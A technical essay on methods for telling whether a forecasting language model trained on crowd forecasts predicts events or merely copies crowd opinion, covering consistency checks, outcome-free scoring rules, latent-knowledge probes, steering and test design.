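When outcomes are unknown, a difference between the student's forecast and the crowd's doesn't show which is better. Suppose the crowd gives an event a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.6. The student has avoided a crowd error if the best attainable probability is 0.6, but has made an error of its own if it is 0.3. Asking about more events doesn't help by itself, because a student that is always 0.3 above the crowd could be right every time or wrong every time.

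Agreement between the student model and the crowd is also hard to interpret, because the student can arrive at a crowd forecast of, say, 0.3 by copying it or by weighing the evidence itself. Burns and colleagues could get some information from agreement rates only because they knew how often the supervisor was right.

Disagreement with the crowd doesn't rule out copying. In the earlier worked example, a student trained on enough crowd labels copies all of the crowd's bias but none of its noise, so its forecast differs from the crowd's by 0.1 on every question.

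### Consistency checks

Some combinations of forecasts are logically inconsistent, and this can be checked before the outcomes are known. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. The model should then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check can't show which.

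Researchers tried four such checks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of cases. Its answers strongly violated Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities, in 58.8% of cases. When the researchers reworded questions, chance variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this to ten rules and a common measure of how badly a model breaks them. They treat the model's forecasts as prices and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them, whatever happens. For an event and its opposite, the guaranteed profit is:

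profit = −2 × log(√(f × (1 − g)) + √((1 − f) × g))

Here f is the forecast for the event and g is the forecast for its opposite. If they add up to 1, the profit is zero. If they are 50% and 60%, the profit is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check.

They then compared models' inconsistency with their Brier scores on resolved questions, some from forecasting platforms and some generated from news articles. A positive correlation means that less consistent models forecast worse. The table shows six of the ten rules. The crowd in the worked example pulls every probability towards 50%, and the last column shows whether its average forecasts would always obey the rule.

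| Rule | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions | Biased crowd obeys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
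| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |

The correlation with the Brier score across all ten rules was 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions. Errors on MMLU, a general exam benchmark, also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that much of the connection may therefore exist because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

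A student that perfectly imitates the crowd can still pass many of these checks. If the best attainable probability is 0.9, the biased crowd's average forecast is 0.82 for the event and 0.18 for its opposite, which add up to 1. The last rule in the table can expose this bias. Suppose A has a 50% chance, and B has a 50% chance if A happens, so the chance of both is 25%. An imitator would give 50%, 50% and 30%, although the first two forecasts imply 25%. This test works only if the student applies the same bias to conditional and combined questions, for which it may have had few crowd labels.

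Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it a better forecaster. For example, a forecaster that always gives 50% passes several consistency checks perfectly. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusts its answers until they are consistent with each other. It became more consistent on the rules they had chosen, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved.

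A failed check shows that the student made an error, but not that the error came from the crowd. Paleka and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-mini as released, and it failed the check on opposites for 58% of platform questions. A crowd-trained student that fails as often might have done so before training.

### Contradictions shared with the crowd

A researcher can look for signs that the student copied the crowd's errors by finding contradictions that appear in both sets of forecasts. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2030 but only 28% by 2035. Anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035, so no information could justify both forecasts. If the student gives 31% and 27%, it may have learned the contradiction from the crowd.

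One such pair could be a coincidence, so the test needs many:

1. Collect several hundred pairs of questions that the student hasn't trained on, where one event implies the other, and get crowd forecasts for both.
2. Ask the student each question separately several times and take the median, to reduce chance variation.
3. Compare how often the student contradicts itself on pairs where the crowd does and on pairs where it doesn't.
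4. Repeat the test on the same model as it was before training on crowd labels.

Suppose the crowd contradicts itself on 40 of 200 pairs. If the student contradicts itself on 12 of those 40 (30%) but on 8 of the other 160 (5%), the difference is more than three times its standard error. If the student showed the same difference before training on the crowd labels, human writing in its original training data would be a likelier cause than those labels.

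The profit measure is not sensitive enough for this purpose. By the same method, forecasts of 30% and 28% allow a guaranteed profit of about 0.0005, a twentieth of the threshold. The pair would fail only if the 2035 forecast dropped from 28% to about 21%. Researchers should therefore compare the direction and size of the contradictions instead of counting failures.

The test assumes that only copying would lead the student to make the same contradictions as the crowd. This can be false if a badly worded question confuses both people and models. A model trained on outcomes would be a useful control, because a question that confuses it too is probably badly worded.

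A student can also pass a consistency test while copying the crowd. Many contradictions in the crowd's forecasts are noise, for instance because different people answered the two questions, and training averages this noise out. Other crowd errors, such as adjusting too little for the deadline, needn't produce a contradiction.

Training a student to be consistent would weaken the test without making the student copy the crowd any less. The student might give 28% by 2030 and 29% by 2035, which are close to the crowd's level and consistent with each other. Fluri and colleagues found that even a prompt can remove some contradictions. When they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question too, its rate of strong violations on opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

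### Comparison with a model trained to predict the crowd

A developer can also train a second copy of the model to predict the crowd's forecast, using questions such as "What will Metaculus' forecast be?" On new questions, the developer asks the student for the probability of each event and compares its answers with the copy's predictions. If they are as close as the predictions of two such copies trained separately, the student may be treating "How likely is this event?" and "What will the crowd forecast?" as the same question.

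But their answers would also be close if the crowd was usually right. As in the proposed experiment on human and small-model errors, the developer therefore needs a reference forecast from a model fitted to outcomes. The share copied is now:

share = average of [(student − reference) × (imitator − reference)] / average of (imitator − reference)²

For the war question, if the reference is 12%, the imitator says 22% and the student says 20%, the share is 0.8.

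The calculation assumes that the reference is close to the best attainable probability. If it isn't, a student that hasn't copied can appear to have done so. Suppose the student always gives the best attainable probability, the imitator is 0.1 away from it, and the reference has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reference's error then appears in both brackets of the top line, and the share comes out at 0.5 instead of 0.

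Using two reference models can reduce this problem. If the developer uses one in the first bracket of each product and the other in the second, and the models' errors are unrelated, the errors cancel out on average and the share in this example returns to 0. But two language models trained on similar text will probably share some errors, so the correction would be incomplete.

The developer could test for copying without a reference by adding a second, more dramatic report of an attack that the news summary already mentions. If the report contains nothing new, it shouldn't change the chance of war, but it might change what people would forecast. A student whose forecast rises as much as the imitator's is probably predicting the crowd. It is hard to find reports that affect people but carry no information about the event, since extra coverage is sometimes a sign that an attack mattered.

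### Whether the crowd later moves towards the student

If the student knows something that the crowd doesn't yet know, the crowd's forecast should move towards the student's as the news comes out. Suppose the crowd says 0.40 when the student says 0.60, and the crowd later moves to 0.50. It has moved 0.10 across a gap of 0.20, which gives a slope of 0.5. Over many questions, a researcher would estimate the slope by fitting:

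later crowd − current crowd = slope × (student − current crowd)

This test relies on a known property of forecasts, which *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses in a different setting. If you give your honest probability now, you shouldn't expect someone who knows everything you know, and more, to give a higher or lower one on average. A student with the best attainable probability should therefore have a slope of about 1 if the later crowd has all of the student's information and uses it well.

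Lee and colleagues suggest using later market prices as labels. They add that a later price can stand in for the outcome if it is far from the earlier price and close to 0 or 1, and if such prices have usually been right. These conditions would be reasonable for the movement test too, though they would remove most slow questions, whose forecasts tend to stay away from 0 and 1.

The slope can be zero even if the student is right. A crowd that always overestimates the chance of war by 10 points won't move towards a student that gives the right probability. The slope can also be positive when the student is wrong, because the crowd may read the student's forecast and move towards it. If the crowd correctly forecasts 0.40 but then gives the student's 0.60 equal weight, it moves to 0.50, and the slope is again 0.5. Researchers can prevent this by keeping the student's forecasts private until the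 later crowd forecast has been recorded.

Noise causes a more serious problem, because a good imitator can score higher than an event predictor on this test. In the worked example, the crowd's random errors of 0.1 differ from one forecast to the next, so a lower forecast usually follows one that happens to be too high. The imitator has learned the crowd's average forecast, and the crowd's later forecasts tend to return to that average, so the imitator's slope is 1. A student that gives the best attainable probability has a slope of only 0.75, because it also avoids the crowd's bias, which the crowd never corrects.

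A crowd predictor could separate the two effects:

later crowd − current crowd = a × (crowd predictor − current crowd) + c × (student − crowd predictor)

The first term covers the crowd's return to its usual opinion. If c is above zero, the student's forecasts also reflect information that will later change that opinion. An imitator's forecasts differ from the crowd predictor's only by noise, so its c should be close to zero. For a student that gives the best attainable probability, c would be 0.5 if the crowd had halved its bias by the later date. If the crowd kept all of its bias, c would also be zero for this student, and the test couldn't distinguish it from an imitator.

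Looking only at questions that are still open creates another false result. Suppose the crowd correctly gives each of many events a 20% chance of happening within a year, and the risk is constant over that year. After six months, the events that haven't happened each have a 10.6% chance of happening in the time left. A student that wrongly said 15% at the start then seems to have predicted the fall, with a slope of 1.9. To avoid this, a researcher has to include the events that did happen and count each as a move to 100%, which brings the average back to 20%.

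The test also needs a fair number of questions. If the standard deviation is 15 points for the crowd's moves and 5 points for the student's disagreements, it would take about 140 independent questions for a slope of 0.5 to be twice its standard error.

### Scoring rules that need no outcome

Economists have designed several ways to reward honest forecasts when nobody will learn the outcome. Most use other people's forecasts in place of the outcome, so scoring a student model this way could reward it for copying those forecasts. The methods below try to avoid this problem in different ways.

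| Method | What scores best | What training on the crowd does |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | Predicting other forecasters | Teaches the student their biases |
| Self-resolving market | Predicting the final forecast | Gives the student errors that the final forecaster may share |
| Bayesian truth serum | An honest answer, if respondents have separate evidence | Removes the separate evidence |
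| Proxy scoring | Predicting the average value of a stand-in for the outcome | Gives the student the stand-in's bias |
| Surrogate scoring | An honest forecast, if its errors are unrelated to the stand-in's | Makes the errors related |

#### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues openly ask forecasters to predict other people's forecasts. They divide people with good forecasting records into two groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. The best strategy should be to research the question, because that is what the other group is doing. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose the method for long-range questions that are hard to score in the ordinary way.

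In an experiment with 1,284 people, some could win a prize for accurately predicting ten events, others could win one for accurately predicting what a panel of superforecasters would say about those events, and the rest couldn't win anything for accuracy. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for those who predicted events, −0.52 for those who predicted superforecasters, and −0.34 for those with no prize for accuracy. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of forecasts, those who predicted events did slightly better than those who predicted superforecasters (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

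People who try to predict good forecasters' answers can become nearly as accurate as people who try to predict events, but only if they don't expect the other forecasters to be biased. Karger, Monrad and colleagues note that someone who thinks the others are too optimistic would score best by matching their optimism. A student model trained on crowd labels has learned to predict the crowd's biases.

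They also note that a forecaster should ignore private information if the other group won't have it, and they propose using large groups to fix this. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. A large group doesn't help when the student is stronger than its crowd, because the student's advantage is what the crowd doesn't know or can't work out.

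#### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan and colleagues' market pays forecasters without needing to know the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed probability of closing. When it closes, it pays the last few forecasters a flat fee and everyone else according to how much closer they brought the forecast to the final one.

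Each person does best by reporting what they expect the final forecast to be. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this can lead to honest forecasts if everyone starts from the same beliefs and the final forecaster has much more evidence than any one participant. The pieces of evidence must also be independent once the outcome is known, so that two people aren't wrong for the same reason.

A human crowd can't serve as the final forecaster for a stronger student. A student that correctly estimates 12% but predicts that the crowd will finish at 22% gets the best score by answering 22%. Training on crowd labels also breaks the independence condition, because the student's errors then come partly from the same crowd.

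*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) doubts that an ordinary market could be settled at its own final price, because the contract would have no value apart from what traders expected others to pay. It describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which the organizers settled at final prices because the replications were taking too long. The traders had expected a normal settlement, so the market's accuracy does not show how they would have behaved if they had known it would be settled at final prices.

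#### Bayesian truth serum

In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) asks respondents to give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. If 30% choose an answer that people expected 20% to choose, its score is log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. Someone with an unusual opinion can therefore do best by stating it honestly. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists political forecasting among the method's uses.

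The method relies on the gap between what people think and what they expect others to think. A panel of crowd-trained students might have no such gap. If every copy forecasts 22% and predicts that every other copy will too, the score is log(1/1) = 0, whether or not 22% is right. Adding the student to a human panel doesn't help, because an insight that only the student has can't be surprisingly common among people.

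#### Proxy and surrogate scoring

Proxy scoring, which *Reciprocal Scoring* cites as a forerunner, scores forecasts in the ordinary way but against a stand-in for the outcome. This ranks forecasters correctly if the stand-in is right on average and its noise is unrelated to their forecasts. The crowd in the worked example isn't right on average, so scoring against its forecasts ranks the imitator (average squared error 0.0100) ahead of a student that gives the best attainable probability (0.0133).

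Surrogate scoring tries to correct for the stand-in's mistakes. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018), the stand-in is a report from another forecaster chosen at random, with error rates that the method estimates. If a yes-or-no stand-in is wrong 20% of the time in both directions, the corrected score when it is "yes" is:

surrogate score = (0.8 × Brier score if yes − 0.2 × Brier score if no) / 0.6

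When the stand-in is "no", the two Brier scores swap places. For a forecast of 70%, the surrogate score is −0.043 if the stand-in is "yes" and 0.623 if it is "no". If the event happens, the stand-in is "yes" 80% of the time, so the surrogate score averages 0.09, which equals the true Brier score. *Replication Markets* (2020) tried this method on forecasts about whether scientific claims would replicate, but couldn't confirm that the method had found the best experts because the true answers weren't available.

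The correction fails if the student copies the stand-in's mistakes. Suppose events happen half the time and the student forecasts 80% whenever the stand-in is "yes" and 20% whenever it is "no". Its true Brier score is 0.16, but its surrogate score is −0.16. A forecaster who always knew the outcome would average 0, so the copier gets a better (lower) score than a perfect forecaster.

This failure could be useful as a test. A real Brier score can't be negative, so a surrogate score clearly below zero over many questions would mean either that the student's errors are related to the stand-in's or that the assumed error rates are wrong. A trainer could estimate the error rates from resolved questions, but crowds may make mistakes at a different rate on questions that take decades to resolve. A student that copied only some of the crowd's mistakes could still score above zero, so a positive score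 wouldn't rule out copying.

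## Can a model's internal activity show whether it predicts the event or the crowd?

A model's internal activity can in principle show whether it predicts the event or the crowd, because it may contain a better estimate than the one the model gives. Researchers have recovered such estimates on factual questions. Doing so is harder for forecasts, because nobody knows the exact probability to look for and a badly designed test can appear to find knowledge that the model never had. Researchers also need a separate experiment to show that the model's answer depends on the information they find.

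### Two probes, one for the event and one for the crowd

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. To train it, researchers leave the model unchanged, record its activations on many questions, and fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum predicts a known label.

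For a student trained on crowd labels, the experiment would need several thousand resolved questions that it hasn't seen:

1. Give the student each question without the crowd forecast, and record its activations just before it starts to answer.
2. On half of the questions, fit an event probe to the outcomes and a crowd probe to the crowd forecasts.
3. On the other half, find the questions where the two probes give different probabilities, and see which one the student's answer is closer to.
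4. Repeat all this with the same model as it was before training on crowd labels.

Researchers can summarize the comparison in step 3 with a weight, w, like the one in the earlier estimate of how many labels imitation takes. If w is 0, the student's answers match the event probe, and if it is 1, they match the crowd probe. Public opinion can be good evidence, so even an ideal forecaster might use it. A well-fitted event probe already accounts for that evidence correctly, so a w above 0 suggests imitation.

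| Result on new questions | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The probes nearly always agree | The crowd is usually right, or the activations don't separate event from opinion |
| They differ, the event probe is more accurate, and answers follow the crowd probe | The student imitates the crowd, although its activations support a better forecast |
| They differ, the event probe is more accurate, and answers follow the event probe | The student predicts events |
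| They differ, but the event probe is no more accurate | The student has no better information, or there were too few outcomes to find it |

Step 4 shows how training on the crowd labels changed the model. If w rose from 0.2 to 0.8 during training while the event probe stayed equally accurate, training changed the model's answers without removing its information about the event.

### Why forecasts are harder to probe than facts

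A probe can look for a fact that a model may have learned, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. When the question is whether a world war will start before 2050, a probe can find at most a probability, because no model has learned the answer. Researchers have to fit the probe to outcomes, which are noisy labels for that probability.

This noise biases the comparison against the event probe. In the earlier worked example, the outcomes have an average variance of 0.167 and the crowd's random errors have a variance of 0.01. By the usual formula for fitted weights, a probe with 100 weights and 5,000 questions would have an expected squared error of about 0.0033 from noise in the outcomes, but only 0.0002 from noise in the crowd forecasts. The student could seem to represent opinion more clearly than the event because the crowd labels are less noisy. Researchers could correct for this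 by replacing each crowd forecast with a random 0 or 1, using the forecast as the probability of a 1, so that both probes learn from similarly noisy labels.

The event probe can also supply knowledge that the student lacks. Suppose the student only imitates the crowd, and its activations contain only the average crowd forecast from the worked example. A probe fitted to outcomes will learn to undo that average's pull towards 50%, so it will still beat the crowd. If the crowd's forecasts are 10 points too high on questions about war, the probe only has to detect those questions and subtract 10 points.

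As a control, researchers could fit a simple correction to the same outcomes, using only the student's answer and the question's subject. The event probe would have to beat this correction to show that the student's internal activity contains information about the event beyond those two inputs.

The model may also have no estimate of the event that is separate from the crowd's view, because its estimate may partly summarize the opinions it has read.

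### Contrast-consistent search

A method that needs no labels would avoid the shortage of outcomes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed one called contrast-consistent search. Collin Burns, the lead author, later led the weak-to-strong experiments too. The method adds "Yes" and then "No" to each question and records the activations for both versions. It then looks for a probe whose two probabilities add up to 1 and are far from 50%, by minimizing:

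loss = (P(yes) + P(no) − 1)² + (the smaller of P(yes) and P(no))²

On ten sets of questions with known answers, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When the team began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 82%. Correctly answered questions lowered the model's accuracy by a similar amount, so the unusual format may have caused the fall, and the result may not show that the model's knowledge survives a misleading prompt.

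*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the loss does not favor knowledge over an arbitrary yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it contains the letter z. For any such property, a probe has zero loss if it gives the answers "yes" and "no" probabilities of 1 and 0 when the property is present, and 0 and 1 when it is absent. The method's result therefore depends on which property is most prominent in the activations.

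Farquhar and colleagues tested this on movie reviews by adding a sentence that gave a character's opinion, chosen at random, of whether the review was positive. The probes then predicted the character's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. The researchers caution that the probe in this test may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. In another test, the prompt described a character who always gave wrong answers about companies, but it didn't include an answer to the question being asked. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave the character's wrong answer on companies. Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments.

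A crowd's opinion would be an even more natural thing for the method to find. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent the beliefs of many groups, and these beliefs can be as consistent as knowledge. The loss also penalizes uncertainty. If an event has a 60% chance, correctly giving 60% to "yes" and 40% to "no" has a loss of 0.16, while giving them 100% and 0% has a loss of zero. Forecasting requires calibration and a way to handle questions without clear-cut answers, both of which the original paper leaves to future work.

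### Models trained to give a character's wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to using an event probe on an imitating student, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. For example, on addition problems with Bob in the prompt, the models were trained to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. Fine-tuning each of eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions produced 96 quirky models.

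The team trained probes to predict the correct answers in Alice's prompts, then tested them on Bob's. A probe could have learned either the right answer or whatever the model was about to output, since the two match in Alice's prompts. Probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the right answer when the model gave Bob's wrong one, but probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance.

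A harder test used only Alice's easiest questions for fitting and Bob's hardest for testing. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random true statement above a random false one. Probes of Bob's answers scored 0.53 and probes of Alice's scored 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between them. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it learned from everything, as its inventors intended.

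These results show that a model can output systematic errors while the right answer remains easy to read from its activations. However, training also required these models to give the right answers for Alice, which encouraged them to retain those answers. Training a student only on crowd labels provides no such encouragement, though fine-tuning on weak labels did preserve useful information in the weak-to-strong experiments. The results also concern factual answers rather than probabilities.

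A forecasting version could train a model with two prompts, using outcome labels under one and crowd labels under the other. Researchers would fit a probe to predict the event from the model's internal activity under the outcome prompt, then apply it under the crowd prompt. If the probe still predicted events better than the crowd did, the model's internal activity would contain an estimate of the event even while the model output the crowd's forecast.

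### Probes on forecasting models

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, probed an 8-billion-parameter model that Eternis had trained to forecast. The model writes a short answer to a question about the news and states how likely the answer is to be right. The probe also estimates how likely the answer is to be right, but from the model's activations.

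The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. The probe and the stated confidence were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones (about 0.76 each), so the probe's lower error doesn't show that the model had better information than it stated. Correcting the stated confidence with past outcomes might have worked as well. In the paper's mathematics test, stated confidence corrected this way was slightly better calibrated than the probe in a model already trained for calibration.

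The evidence of unstated information is better in GLM-4.5-Air, a general model, where the probe had a ranking score of 0.78 and stated confidence had 0.69. Rescaling the stated numbers couldn't have closed this gap, because it doesn't change their ranking.

The team also removed news articles from the 8-billion-parameter model's prompts, one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning didn't change. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast in 79% of these 107 cases. A student's written reasons are therefore weak evidence about whether it relied on public opinion. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of the model skip the reasoning, it still gave its usual answer on 67% of test questions, which is a good reason to probe before the reasoning starts.

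These probes test whether an answer is right, not whether it predicts the event or the crowd. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It finds features inside the model Gemma 3 27B by contrasting answers that pick the prediction market's favorite with answers that pick what eventually happened. But it assumes that the model already knows the outcomes from its training data, so the contrast is between the crowd's opinion and the model's memory of the outcome. It doesn't show that a model separates the crowd's opinion from its own estimate of a future event.

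Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, compared training on outcomes alone with training on both outcomes and human forecasts. A small language model read each question along with a larger model's forecast, and an added component turned the small model's activations into a new forecast. When the larger model was Claude Sonnet 4, its own forecasts had a Brier score of 0.146. The new forecasts scored 0.128 after training on outcomes and 0.125 after training on both. The crowd scored 0.061, so it was a much stronger forecaster than the models. Dai and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model itself, so the result can't show what its activations contained before training.

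### Probes for other people's beliefs

The two-probe experiment can work only if models represent what people believe separately from what is true or likely. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) provides some evidence that they do. It used stories in which a character believes something false. In two models with about 7 billion parameters, linear probes could separately decode the character's belief and the view of an all-knowing reader. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that its probe for what people of a given era believed was almost unrelated to its probe for truth.

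A crowd probe may be less reliable than an event probe, though. According to a review of this research in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's representation of other people's beliefs changes with prompt details that shouldn't matter, while its representation of the all-knowing view is fairly stable. Researchers should therefore word each forecasting question in several ways and check that the crowd probe gives similar answers. The crowd probe may also be less reliable because a forecasting model has to infer what thousands of strangers expect, whereas a story states what the character saw.

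### Whether the answer uses what the probe finds

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that a probe can accurately read information that the model doesn't use. For example, a student model may represent what Metaculus users expect without using that information in its forecast.

Researchers can test use by changing the activations while the model runs, which they call steering:

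1. Find a change to the activations that raises the crowd probe's probability by 10 points and leaves the event probe's alone.
2. Make this change while the student answers new questions, and record how far its forecasts move.
3. Do the same with random changes of equal size, as a control.
4. Repeat the test with a change that moves only the event probe.

If the student's forecasts rise by 8 points in step 2 but hardly move in step 3, they depend on its representation of opinion. If they don't move in step 2, the student may not use opinion, or it may use another copy of that information.

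The test becomes unreliable when the two probes are very similar. If their weights have a cosine similarity of 0.98 (where 1 means the same direction), only about a fifth of the crowd probe's direction is separate from the event probe's. The change has to be about five times as large to have the same effect on the crowd probe. A change that large may push the activations into a range where the model no longer behaves normally.

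The type of probe matters too. Mallen and colleagues found that the difference between average activations for true and false statements affected their models' outputs far more than the weights of a fitted classifier did. For forecasts, researchers could use the difference between average activations for questions with high and low crowd forecasts, after removing the part shared with the event probe.

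Researchers could also remove the crowd direction from the student's activations and score its forecasts again on resolved questions. If its Brier score improved more than it did after removing a random direction, the student had been using crowd opinion in a way that made its forecasts worse.

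## Can questions that resolve show how a model answers those that do not?

Questions that resolve can only partly show how a model answers those that do not. They can show whether, on similar questions, a student model trained on crowd forecasts predicts events or the crowd's opinion, though nobody appears to have published the full experiment. The same student could still behave differently on a question due to resolve in 2050. The evidence about forecasts that far ahead comes mostly from one small study of people and from simulated games.

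### Two copies of one model

A direct test would train copies of the same model on the same questions with different labels:

1. Collect several thousand resolved questions, each with a crowd forecast from a recorded date and the news available on that date.
2. Split them by time, so that every training question resolved before the first test question opened.
3. Train one copy on the crowd forecasts and another on the outcomes, using the same articles, scoring rule and computing power.
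4. Train a third copy on crowd forecasts shuffled among the questions, as a control.
5. On the later questions, compare the Brier scores of the three copies, the original model and the crowd.

The control shows how much of any improvement comes from the labels. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used a similar control on 2,300 test questions. For one model, 33% of forecasts had a Brier score below 0.05 after fine-tuning, compared with 23% for both the original model and a copy trained on randomized labels.

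Separate studies have covered the two main arms. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on outcomes, and Levy trained much smaller ones on market prices. The models differ so much that comparing their results would reveal little about the labels. A fourth copy could learn from both kinds of label, as Lee and colleagues propose, with less weight on markets that have few participants.

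### Keeping the answers out

Outcomes can leak even if every question opened after the model's release. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If researchers score the question in 2025, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model could work this out from the scoring date. At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way. Researchers should therefore keep a question only if they would know the answer by the scoring date whichever way it went.

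Search results leak information too. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 still prominently featured the city's virology institute, because the search engine ranks old pages using newer information. Giving every copy the same articles, saved when the question was open, would be safer.

A copy trained on outcomes also learns recent news, such as who won last year's election, which may help it predict this year's laws, while a copy trained on crowd forecasts learns only who people expected to win. The first copy could therefore score better even if it is no better at forecasting. To prevent this, researchers could give both copies a summary of what happened during the training period.

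### Separate results for each kind of crowd error

A student can beat the crowd just by averaging out the noise in its forecasts, so a good overall score could hide errors copied from the crowd. Suppose the crowd's forecasts are 10 percentage points too high on questions about vivid dangers, which make up a tenth of the set, and right on the rest. A student that copies this error adds 0.01 to its Brier score on those questions but only 0.001 to its overall score.

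Researchers should therefore group the questions by the errors that crowds are known to make, before seeing any results. The groups could include questions about dangers, AI progress, unlikely events and events with long deadlines. Within each group, researchers would compare the forecasts with how often the events happened. If the crowd gives conflicts an average chance of 30% but only 20% of them happen, a student that averages 29% has probably learned the crowd's bias, while one that averages 21% has mostly avoided it.

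### How many questions the test needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a Brier difference of 0.01 between two copies. They take the difference between the copies' scores on each question, and these differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists), they need:

questions = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.1 / 0.01)² = 784

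The 1.96 is the number of standard errors at which a result counts as significant, and adding 0.84 raises the chance of reaching that threshold from 50% to 80%. These figures apply when every event has a 50% chance, one copy forecasts 50%, and the other is off by 10 percentage points. If the second copy were off by only 5 points, the test would need 3,136 questions.

A standard deviation of 0.1 may be too low. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) compared a model before and after fine-tuning on 230 events and found an improvement of 0.176 (95% interval 0.139 to 0.214), which implies a standard deviation of about 0.29. Judging by its scores, the paper used a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors on every possible answer, which doubles the score for yes-or-no questions. Halving the standard deviation to 0.145 to correct for this still raises the number of questions needed to about 1,650, although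 two trained copies might differ less than a model does before and after training.

The formula also assumes independent questions. If questions come in groups of m, and score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number needed rises to:

784 × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 20 questions about each election and a correlation of 0.1 between them, about 2,270 questions are needed. If a shared event such as a pandemic gives any two questions from the same period a correlation above about 0.0013, no number of questions from that period is enough. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends testing over several separate periods and making the forecasts on a different date for each.

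Each group of crowd errors needs a sample of this size. An early count reproduced in the same paper lists 2,027 ForecastBench questions from forecasting platforms, of which only 133 were about security and defense. A test of whether students copy the crowd's errors about war would need many more of these.

### From quick questions to slow ones

Resolved questions are mostly short-term ones. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the average time from forecast to resolution was 38 days. Adding the few long-range questions that have already resolved can add bias. A question asking whether a world war will start before 2050 can resolve in 2026 only if the war starts, so a trainer who collects the outcomes of such questions today will find only yeses.

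Crowds may also be better at questions that resolve quickly, because forecasters get feedback on them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially from AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. A crowd label for such a question therefore depends heavily on which group supplies it. The forum post *the promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that one tournament's long-range forecasts read more like opinion polls than predictions.

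A student model might learn to treat quick and slow questions differently. Suppose a trainer uses outcomes as labels for quick questions and crowd forecasts for slow ones. The student that best fits these labels predicts events on quick questions and the crowd's opinion on slow ones, and it can tell them apart by the deadline in the question. Its record on quick questions would look excellent but would not show how well it predicts the outcomes of slow ones.

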